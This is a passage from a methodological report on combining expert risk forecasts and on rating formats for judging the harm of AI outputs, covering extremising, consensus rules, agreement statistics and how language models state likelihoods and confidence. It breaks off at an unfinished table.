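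Forecasters call the remedy extremising. The analyst usually raises the pooled odds to a power γ greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. The coin example needs a power of about 1.6. How much to extremise depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of close team-mates needs little extremising, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot.

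Results from scored tournaments fairly strongly support extremising. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) reports that a log-odds mean with a scaling factor significantly outperformed other methods in a large geopolitical contest. Neyman cites work by Satopää and others in which a power of 2 performed well on real data. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes a study of more than 2,000 forecasters in the US intelligence tournament, in which extremising improved the pooled forecasts. Another analysis of the same data found that experts' forecasts needed less extremising than other people's, and medians less than means.

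Extremising doesn't always help. Han and Budescu calculated, with hindsight, which power would have made each individual economist's forecasts for the euro area most accurate. The median was 0.91 for inflation and 0.73 for unemployment. A power below 1 makes a forecast less extreme, so more than half of those forecasts were already too extreme. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) also warns that extremising is not guaranteed to improve a forecast, but finds that forecasts based on different information are more likely than not to need it.

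The method can be badly wrong for rare events. A power of 2 turns the five experts' 4.0% into 0.18%, which lowers the expected deaths from a million-death catastrophe from about 40,000 to about 1,800. The reason to push a forecast is that several people's evidence points the same way, so the push should be away from their prior, the probability they held before seeing that evidence. The prior is 50% for the coin but hardly ever 50% for a catastrophe.

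Suppose two experts start at 1%, see different evidence, and both move up to 4%. Each expert's odds are now 1/24. Tammet and colleagues give the correct formula for a shared prior π and evidence that is independent once the outcome is fixed:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π = 1/24 × 1/24 × 99 = 0.172

The correct probability is therefore 14.7%. Extremising away from 50% with a power of 2 gives 0.17%, about 85 times lower, even though both experts had found reasons to worry. For AI catastrophe, nobody knows what prior the experts had or whether they shared one, so an analyst can't be sure whether to move the combined estimate up or down. Experts on AI risk also read many of the same papers, which weakens the case for adjusting the estimate at all.

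The answer format can also change whether the adjustment raises or lowers a probability. When probabilities are spread over several categories, Han and Budescu move them away from an equal split. With a power of 2, a 30% chance of catastrophe falls to 16% if the question was yes or no, where the neutral point is 50%. If "catastrophic" was one of five levels, the neutral point is 20%, and the same 30% rises to 42% (before any rescaling to make the five levels add up to 100%).

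The tournaments support combining answers more strongly than they support any one rule for combining them on rare risks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The medians may have done slightly better than a forecast of no change, but they did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

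### Combining ratings and words

Ordinal answers can be combined in fewer ways. An analyst can report the median category, the share of people at or above a cut-off, or the mean of the category numbers. Suppose 100 experts rate three hazards.

| Hazard | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Median | Share rating it 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 10 | 38 | 52 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 3.42 |
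| G | 30 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 35 | 3 | 35% | 3.10 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 55 | 15 | 30 | 3 | 30% | 3.75 |

Each hazard comes first on one of the three summaries. The mean assumes equal steps between categories. The median doesn't, but it also doesn't show the 35 experts who gave G the top rating. The share above a cut-off shows that minority, and is probably the most useful summary for someone worried about the worst outcomes. However, F comes first if the cut-off is 4 instead of 5.

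Answers from surveys with different formats are even harder to combine. A 2 out of 5, an "unlikely" and a 4% have no common unit, so an analyst has to convert them to a common scale first, and every way of doing that adds an assumption.

| Conversion | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with the middle of its official range | Respondents knew the range, and their beliefs centre on the middle of it |
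| Replace a word with the number readers typically attach to it | Respondents use the word as those readers do, for this kind of event |
| Divide 0–100% into equal parts, so that 2 out of 5 becomes 30% | Raters had equal steps of probability in mind |
| Ask some people in both formats and apply their pattern to the rest | Everyone else would translate their beliefs in the same way |

Converting answers to probabilities before averaging them can introduce large errors. The engineer from the start of this report believed the risk was 4%, and would have answered "unlikely" in words or 2 on a rating scale. If three surveys had each recorded one of these answers, an analyst might convert "unlikely" to 32.5%, the middle of the American intelligence range, and treat the 2 as 30%. The mean would be 22%, more than five times what she believes. If the analyst instead used the middle of the climate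 panel's range for "unlikely" (16.5%) and a rating scale whose second category means 0.01–0.1%, the mean would be about 7%.

The best of these conversions uses answers from people who were asked in both formats, because it at least measures how people translate their beliefs from one format to the other. Without such data, it is safer to keep the surveys separate and compare only whether their respondents rank the same hazards in the same order.

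### What counts as consensus?

The typical answer doesn't show how much people agree. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts used scales from 1 to 5 to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk, and how responsible each actor was for addressing it. The study's chart captions define consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median.

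On a five-point scale, answers within one point of the median cover a wide range. If the median is 3, any answer from 2 to 4 counts as agreement, which is like counting every answer from 25 to 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 as agreement with 50. Suppose that, of 100 experts, 5 rate an actor 1, 30 rate it 2, 35 rate it 3, 25 rate it 4 and 5 rate it 5. They meet the 90% condition, even though 30 call the actor "minimally vulnerable" and 25 call it "highly vulnerable".

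To address this problem, Saeri and colleagues added a second condition, that a majority of experts must choose the median itself. The required share is more than 60% in the study's methods section but more than 50% in a supplementary file. The second condition makes the rule, which they call conservative, much stricter in the middle of the scale but less so at the top. If the median is 5, at least half the experts must already have chosen 5, because it is the highest rating.

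The results fit that pattern. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the actor-risk combinations whose median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those whose median was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and disagree more about mid-level vulnerability.

The end of the scale could produce much of this difference by itself. In the ordered-probit model, each rating comes from a hidden judgment on a continuous line, here with cut-offs at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. In this example, two groups of experts have hidden judgments with the same spread, a standard deviation of 1.

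| | Hidden average of 3 | Hidden average of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the median category | 38% | 69% |
| Share within one point of the median | 87% | 93% |
| Consensus? | No | Yes |

The second group disagrees just as much, but everyone with a hidden judgment above 4.5 has to tick the same box. The experts may well agree more about obvious victims than about doubtful ones, so this doesn't prove that their agreement was an illusion. Fitting the model to the study's public data would estimate the hidden spread for each combination, and using a scale with more room at the top would test the explanation directly.

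### What can experts do before anyone pools their answers?

Some disagreement comes from misread definitions or from facts that only one person knows, and no formula for combining answers can fix that. A Delphi study tries to remove such disagreement before combining the answers, using anonymous rounds that let people correct misunderstandings without deferring to famous participants. But Saeri and colleagues filled in the later forms with each person's earlier answers, which saved effort and also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Those who did move towards the group may have learned something or may just have conformed.

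The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi method. Experts first research the question and answer it alone, usually with a low, a high and a best estimate. They then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the differences and privately give a second estimate. The experts don't have to agree, because the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

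Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the protocol to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They split the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part, and a computer draws repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

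In a model with several steps, it also matters whether experts' answers are averaged before or after the steps are multiplied. If one expert gives two steps a 10% chance each and another gives them 50% each, their overall probabilities are 1% and 25%, with a mean of 13%. Averaging each step first gives 30% × 30%, or 9%.

Roger Cooke's method, which he calls the classical model, gives some experts more weight than others. Each expert first answers test questions whose true answers the organisers know. For each question, she gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below her 5% value and one above her 95% value. Experts get more weight for coming close to that pattern and for giving narrow ranges, and those who do badly may get none. The analyst then takes a weighted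 arithmetic mean. The pooled answer would be 3% if only the experts who said 1% and 5% got weight, in equal shares, and 35% if only those who said 20% and 50% did.

Tournament results support parts of these procedures. The Good Judgment Project's trained teams were more accurate than untrained people working alone, which suggests that exchanging reasons helps, though the training accounts for some of the gap. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) cites a study in which team forecasts beat prediction markets once analysts favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. That study doesn't show how much the weighting alone contributed. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tested keeping only the best ten or twenty of thirty forecasts on each question. Choosing them by signals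 about the forecaster worked better than by signals about the single forecast.

These results all come from questions whose answers became known fairly soon. To use Cooke's weights for AI catastrophe, organisers would have to assume that people who do well on test questions also judge the risk of catastrophe better. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, near-term accuracy was almost unrelated to long-term estimates, so weights based on it would have moved the pooled estimate up or down mostly by chance.

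## Which format suits people who rate the harm of AI outputs?

People who rate the outputs of AI models can read what they are judging, whereas forecasters have to imagine an AI catastrophe. A rater typically sees a user's message and a chatbot's answer, then decides whether the answer is harmful or how harmful it is. Developers use these judgments to train filters that block harmful answers, to reward or penalise a model during training, and to compare finished models.

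Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. Raters could judge that answer in six formats.

| Format | Question | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does it break the rule against dangerous medical advice? | Yes |
| Ordered severity levels | How harmful is it, from 1 to 5? | 4 |
| Continuous slider | How harmful is it, from 0 to 100? | 78 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two answers is more harmful? | The first |
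| Best-worst scaling | Which of these four is most harmful, and which is least? | The second and the fourth |
| Stated probability | What is the chance that it breaks the rule? | 85% |

### Whether it is harmful, or how harmful

A filter has to block an answer or let it through, so a yes-or-no label suits it. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) adds that such judgments are more consistent, and that a reader can trace each point in a total score to a specific criterion. Part of that consistency is due to chance, however, because two people who guess at random agree half the time with two options but only a fifth of the time with five.

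Yes-or-no questions are still hard near the boundary of a rule. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, ten raters judged whether each item broke a stated rule. On answers written to be borderline, individual raters matched the dataset's AI-generated labels 72.6% of the time, and the majority matched them 82.7%. If each rater independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every answer, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time. The shortfall suggests that on some answers most raters shared a view that differed from the label.

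Severity levels let raters distinguish a tasteless joke from a dangerous dose. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) collected 82,256 ratings of eight models' answers, using 17 raters for the older models and 12 for the newer ones. The scale had five levels, each with a description. Raters who disagreed mostly differed by one level, especially between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". A flat refusal scores 1, the same as a useful, harmless answer, so the raters flagged refusals separately. Refusals made up 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o and 0.4% for its successor, GPT-5, a change that the severity levels alone would not have shown.

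Researchers also have to decide which rating to use when two raters choose different levels. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used the more severe one. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of misinformation, used the lower one when no third person had settled the disagreement, to avoid exaggerating its own result. Each rule suits its purpose, but the first would make the same outputs look more dangerous. When one answer has several problems, *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses the worst severity instead of adding them up, since three problems at level 1 do not amount to one at level 3.

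*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people each rate 150 user requests on a slider from 0 to 100, with an example at each end (asking about the weather in Seattle was a 0). The ratings correlated at 0.59 with the level of harm the researchers had intended for each request. People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. The study did not test whether a five-level scale would have captured the same differences.

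Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared rating scales by their effect on training. They trained models on toxicity ratings from 1,095 people and found that five-point labels reduced toxicity about 22% more than yes-or-no labels did. All the raters had used the five-point scale, and the researchers created the yes-or-no labels afterwards by merging answers and dropping the neutral ones. The result is a good reason to keep the detail that raters give, but it doesn't show that a five-point question gets better answers than a yes-or-no question.

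### Comparing answers with one another

Comparisons don't depend on what each rater means by a 4, because the rater only has to put answers in order. But they can still be a poor measure of harm if the question is about something else. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians, who picked the better of two medical answers and also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. In 46% of the comparisons with full ratings, the clinician rated the preferred answer no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one.

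That figure overstates the problem, because the preferred answer was rated strictly lower in only 4% of comparisons. The other 42% were ties, many of which could have been between two safe answers. Still, length, clarity and completeness explained the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Someone who wants to know which answer is safer should therefore ask raters about safety directly instead of asking which answer is better.

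*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked three raters which of two items was riskier, to check a five-level safety scale. When the items were at least two levels apart, the raters picked the expected one 80% of the time and the wrong one 6% of the time (the rest were ties). For neighbouring levels, the figures were 62% and 16%.

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question. *Ruddit* (2021), which applied it to offensive comments on Reddit, explains that a rater who picks the two extremes from four items has ordered five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) gives the usual score, which is the share of times people chose an item as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. If an answer appears in ten sets and raters call it the most harmful six times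 and the least harmful once, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found that best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable results than a rating scale for the same number of annotations. They studied how positive or negative words and phrases are, so the advantage may be different for judgments of harm.

Both kinds of comparison measure only how harmful answers are relative to each other. Raters have to pick a "most harmful" and a "least harmful" answer from a set of four, even if all four are harmless or all four are dangerous. A developer who wants to block answers above some level of harm therefore needs at least a few direct ratings to find where that level falls in the ranking.

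### Asking for the chance that a rule is broken

The closest examples of stated probabilities come from research on everyday inference. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 328 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to say how likely one statement was, given another. They saw a guide to the parts of the slider and got feedback on five practice questions. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes a stricter approach, in which raters first had to pass a test on events with known odds. For a coin toss, only answers between 37.5% and 62.5% were acceptable. Raters' answers overall also had to correlate above 0.7 with the correct ones. Forty people qualified.

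A question about harmful outputs needs a defined event, such as "trained reviewers will decide that this answer breaks the rule". The reviewers can decide within days, so organisers can soon calculate a Brier score for each rater. Answering with a probability also lets raters show how unsure they are, whereas a plain "yes" could mean 55% or 99%.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The percentage of identical ratings is a poor measure of agreement, because it rises when a scale has few options or when nearly every answer is harmless. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

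alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The nominal version weights all mismatches equally. The ordinal version gives a mismatch more weight when more of the ratings lie between the two chosen levels. Suppose two panels of two raters each judge six answers on a three-level scale.

| Answer | Panel X | Panel Y |
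|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| C | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| E | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| F | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| **Nominal alpha** | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| **Ordinal alpha** | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Panel X has two small disagreements and panel Y has one large one. Y looks better on the nominal version because it has fewer mismatches. In this example, the ordinal version makes the gap between 1 and 3 twice the gap between neighbouring levels, then squares each gap, so Y's mismatch counts four times as much as each of X's. The ordinal version is right for severity levels because calling a deadly answer harmless is a worse error than being one level out.

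The same thing happens with real ratings. For *Beyond Belief*, two people graded 60 replies on a three-point scale and agreed on 70% of them. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was 0.54 when all mismatches counted equally and 0.67 when larger ones counted more. Only two of the 18 disagreements crossed the cutoff used for the study's main result, so the raters agreed on which side of it 58 of the 60 replies fell.

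Alpha can also be low when raters mostly agree. In the study by Ford and colleagues, alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although exact agreement was 79% and 71%. About 81% of the ratings for each model were "not at all harmful", and most of Claude's other ratings were "mildly harmful". GPT-4o had more ratings in the top two levels (9%, compared with 4% for Claude), which gave raters more clear cases to agree on. Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure meant for such lopsided data, was about 0.95 for both models.

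A high alpha also doesn't prove that a scale works. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found an alpha of 0.76 among AI raters on a question about violence in online comments, even though the thresholds between its five options were out of order. Human raters had trouble with a similar scale for genocide, and the dataset's creators reduced it to two options.

### Different use of the scale, or different views of harm?

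Suppose Dina rates the harm of an insulting joke as 2 and a dangerous dose as 4. Eli rates them 3 and 5, and Fay rates them 4 and 2. Eli may see the answers as Dina does and just use higher numbers. Fay thinks the joke is worse, so shifting her ratings up or down won't make them match Dina's.

Sachdeva and Boudol use a model that estimates such shifts. In the hate speech data they studied, 11,143 people rated comments on ten questions. For each rating level k, the model is

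log(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = comment − question − rater − threshold for k

The four terms stand for how hateful the comment is, how hard it is to score highly on the question, how high the rater sets the bar, and how hard it is to reach level k. If one rater's bar is one unit higher than another's, the stricter rater's odds of moving up a level are about 2.7 times lower for every comment. The model can correct for Eli's habit but not for Fay's opinion, which shows up as a poor fit. Even Eli's ratings are ambiguous, because he may sincerely think both answers are worse than Dina does. Giving all raters the same examples for each level would help show whether he does.

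*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) allows for the possibility that groups use a rating scale differently. It checks whether a group's higher scores go with a greater chance that a reference panel calls the item unsafe, and whether the group separates safe items from unsafe ones. On ratings of AI-generated images, Black raters matched the reference least well of the groups compared when other crowd raters supplied it, but not when experts following written guidelines did. A developer who dropped raters for disagreeing with the crowd could therefore lose people who had noticed real violations.

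Raters sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to scales or values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement that need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Judging the user's request instead of the answer | Better training and checks |
| Ambiguous policy | A ban on "offensive language" that leaves out quotation for teaching | Clearer wording |
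| Different values | Different views of what counts as harm | A decision about whose views should count, and how |

A majority vote treats all three alike. The boundaries can blur, though, because clarifying a rule about offence often means choosing between people's values.

Demographic groups only roughly predict those values. Ali and colleagues found that men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did, but agreement within each group was low, with an alpha of 0.38 for toxicity in both. In the slider study by Li and colleagues, raters' demographic and psychological traits by themselves explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests explained 27%.

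### Keeping the disagreement

Some datasets keep every rating so that later users can study the disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes one in which a diverse pool of raters gave over 2.5 million safety ratings to 1,340 conversations. Keeping every rating also keeps the errors, and the paper acknowledges that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and badly designed questions.

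Suppose six of ten raters call one answer harmful and all ten call another harmful. A majority vote labels both "harmful", so a filter trained on those labels with the usual logarithmic penalty does best by giving both a 100% probability of harm. A filter trained on the share of raters who called each answer harmful does best by giving the first 60% and the second 100%. A majority vote fixes the cut-off at 50%, whereas training on the shares lets the developer choose to block anything that at least 30% of people would call harmful, or set a higher cut-off for a less sensitive product.

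Estimating a distribution takes more raters than a vote does. With ten independent raters, an observed share of 60% is compatible with a true share from about 30% to 90%. With three raters, the only possible observed shares are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

Ali and colleagues found that training on all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority vote (0.242 compared with 0.158). Averaging the ratings into a single label worked nearly as well (0.229), although it provides fewer training examples than keeping every rating. Much of the benefit may therefore come from including the minority's ratings, even in an average, rather than from having more examples. Using only unanimous ratings reduced toxicity least, by 0.039.

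An average is less useful for predicting what a particular person will find harmful. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 examples of one person's ratings, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by about 20 points out of 100. The error was about 26 points when the examples were average ratings instead.

### Why 60% of raters is not a 60% chance of harm

If a filter is trained on the share of raters who called each answer harmful, a score of "0.6" means it predicts that 60% of similar raters would call the answer harmful. People may misread the score as a 60% risk of harm. The score could change if the developer recruited different raters, even if the answer and its effects on users stayed the same.

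The share of raters who call an output harmful can be higher or lower than the chance that it seriously injures someone. Perhaps 90% of raters would call a crude insult harmful, though it is very unlikely to injure anyone. Perhaps only 20% would notice a subtly wrong drug dose. If one reader in a hundred follows the advice and 30% of those end up in hospital, the chance of serious injury is 0.3% per reader, or 3,000 people among a million readers. Raters can't tell from the text how many readers will follow the advice or how many of those will be injured. Elhassan and colleagues likewise note that their clinicians' scores do not measure what happens to patients.

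The names researchers give their scores can add to the confusion. Wang and colleagues sorted requests and answers into five levels using the verdicts of three AI judges. Items that all three judged safe are at the bottom, items that all three judged unsafe are at the top, and items they disagreed on are in between. A filter trained on these levels produces a "continuous risk score". The team checked the order of the levels by showing that the share of items labelled unsafe in other datasets rose from level to level. That supports reading the score as a prediction of labels, but not as a measure of severity, because a mildly unsafe answer that every judge recognises as unsafe gets a higher level than a potentially fatal one on which they disagree.

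"Calibrated" also has two meanings here. It can mean that a model's answers match the spread of views in a population, or that its estimates match how often harm occurs. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the first meaning, and according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few researchers have tried to train models to be calibrated in this sense. Such a model could reproduce public opinion about a drug dose perfectly and still be wrong about how many people the dose would hurt. To estimate that number, developers would have to ask people who know about overdoses for the probability of a defined injury, and check their answers against medical records where possible.

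## Can AI models give usable risk judgments, and in which format?

AI models are cheap and readily available, unlike experts who can estimate how many people a wrong drug dose would hurt. Kauk asked AI models his question about existential risk 3,330 times for about $35 in total. A developer can ask a model for a word, a rating or a probability, just as one would ask a person. With some models, the developer can also see the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

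### Likelihood words

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven likelihood words, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked ten times for each word, in one version requesting only the number and in another also an explanation. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave the other words higher numbers than people did in the human studies. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

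Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. If a model writes "unlikely" for a 25% chance and a reader takes the word to mean 15%, the reader will underestimate the risk the model was reporting.

Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent across attempts, but the models differed more from one another and came no closer to the human averages. It also introduced new mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90% chance after reasoning about it. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a 1 out of 100 because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

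In a third, round-trip test, the model received a number and returned a word for it, then received that word in a separate query and returned a number. The error is the distance between the two numbers. If the starting numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always returns 50 will be off by 25 points on average. A model that uses few distinct numbers also has some unavoidable error. With k evenly spaced values, the average distance to the nearest one is 25/k points, or 5 points for five values.

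GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points, and 12 of the 19 models had average errors below 9. Four small models did worse than answering 50 every time would have. Of these, Petridis and colleagues found only Mistral-7B's answers clearly indistinguishable from chance, though Llama3-8B was borderline.

A model that does well on the round trip uses its words consistently, but those words may still be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions using likelihood words, then calculated the value for each word that best predicted whether the answers were correct. They compared those values with a table of values for 115 expressions from studies of people. Some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions follow.

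| Expression | People's average | Value that best fits GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

The exact values in the table are not very reliable. Taken literally, they imply that GPT-4o was usually wrong when it wrote "very likely", but they are fitted numbers, not the share of answers that were correct, and they come from only 300 questions per dataset. "Can" and "reasonable to assume" have the same fitted value as "very likely", which suggests that there was too little data to tell them apart. GPT-4o is also an old model. The more reliable finding is that values fitted to a model predicted its mistakes better than the human table did. On school maths problems, the human table did worse than chance for GPT-4o.

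Petridis and colleagues describe a study by Belem and others (2024), which found that models give the same expression of uncertainty a higher number when it is attached to a statement they rate as true. People do this too, but much less. When a model converts an expert's "unlikely" into a percentage, the percentage may therefore partly reflect the model's own estimate of how likely the claim is.

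### Three ways to get a probability

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely a chatbot's answer is to break a rule. She can ask a model for a number, and it might answer "95%". She can ask it a yes-or-no question 20 times, and if it answers "yes" 17 times, her estimate is 85%. Or she can look up the probability the model gave to "yes". A model writes in small pieces of text, called tokens, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If "yes" had a probability of 0.88, her estimate is 88%.

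If the model answers immediately, counting its "yes" answers over repeated attempts is a slow way of estimating the token probability of "yes". If it reasons first, each attempt may follow a different argument, and the token probability from one attempt shows only how likely the model is to answer "yes" after that argument.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy* (2026) argues for using token probabilities because they directly show what a model has learned, without relying on its ability to report its own uncertainty. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared methods of estimating a model's confidence on four sets of texts that Qwen3-32B had to classify.

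| Method | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | 0.235 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Ask for the two likeliest answers, with a number for each | 0.202 | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Sample four answers and count | 0.296 | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Sample four stated numbers and average them | 0.238 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
| Read the token probability of the answer | 0.283 | 0.623 | 1.0 |
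| Weight each digit of the stated number by its token probability | 0.234 | 0.670 | 1.7 |
| Random numbers | 0.223 | 0.482 | 1.0 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into bands of similar confidence. Random numbers contain no information about which answers are right, yet they had lower calibration error than five of the six real methods. Comparing the methods therefore also requires the third column, where guessing would score 0.5. Counting scored poorly there, partly because four samples allow only a few different results.

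As an example of digit weighting, suppose the model writes "95%". The first digit had a 70% chance of being 9, a 20% chance of being 8 and a 10% chance of being 7, and the second had an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The first digit contributes 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 7) = 86 and the second contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the weighted confidence is 90%. This method takes almost no extra computation, but Merdjanovska and colleagues point out that several large providers don't release the token probabilities it requires.

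No method of measuring a model's confidence is best in every case. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt under which they read the answer's token probability. The average token probability rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and its probability. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower calibration error. Stated confidence was also fragile in other ways. It was only about 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one, and rewording a correct answer could change it by 11 points.

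*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators always report which kind of confidence they tested. This matters because users mostly see stated confidence, while developers may have tested the other kind.

Training can improve all of these methods. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), confidence from weighted digits had a Brier score of 0.312 on questions unlike those used in training, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Extra training in calibration lowered it to 0.228. When the researchers sampled several answers and averaged the confidence stated with the most common one, the training reduced the calibration error on such questions from 0.305 to 0.182. That still leaves an average gap of about 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, which is large for someone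 who wants to act on the numbers.

All these tests used questions with known answers, and two of the methods don't work well for forecasts. One is to ask a yes-or-no question several times and count the answers. If a model's best estimate of a catastrophe is 5%, its best answer to "Will it happen?" is "no" every time, so the count gives 0%. Reading the token probability of "yes" has much the same problem. For an unlikely event, the developer has to ask for the probability itself, and can then average several answers or weight the possible digits by their token probabilities.

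### Models as graders

Models that grade text or their own answers on a numbered scale tend to use only a few of its values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For each of the six main models, the three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of all answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers exactly 100, but only 79% of those were correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that smaller models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

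Dai and Wang then changed the scale. They measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the best possible given the model's accuracy, with 1 as the ideal. Their results, averaged over seven models, are as follows:

| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Every model did better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, though GPT-5.2's efficiency rose only from 0.92 to 0.95. Changing the limits had a larger, harmful effect. When the lowest allowed rating was 60, models kept answering near the top instead of using the whole range, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's answers fell well outside the limits.

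The direction of the scale also matters. Reversing the labels at its ends made GPT-5.2 perform slightly worse. In early trials, some models had read the scale backwards, so Petridis and colleagues added a reminder that higher means more likely.

A different format, the 0–5 scale, did best when models graded other people's text. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score 150 items, including toxic statements and moral choices, on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100, where 1 is perfect agreement.

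The 0–5 scale was the worst for Dai and Wang, who allowed only whole numbers and therefore only six possible answers. It was the best for Li, Zhao and colleagues, but they allowed fractions such as 3.7 on any scale, so the two results don't really conflict. The best scale also varied by task, and with 150 items some of these differences may be due to chance.

A model's scores on one scale closely matched its own scores on another for toxicity, with average agreement of about 0.95, but agreement fell to 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers. A 3 out of 5 in one study and a 60 out of 100 in another are therefore not interchangeable when the judgment is subjective. Li, Zhao and colleagues also cite studies in which model graders favoured whichever option came later in a list, so developers who use pairwise comparisons should run each pair in both orders.

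Token probabilities can recover some of the detail that clustering hides. Suppose a model is grading an answer's harm from 1 to 5 and assigns these probabilities to the possible scores.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

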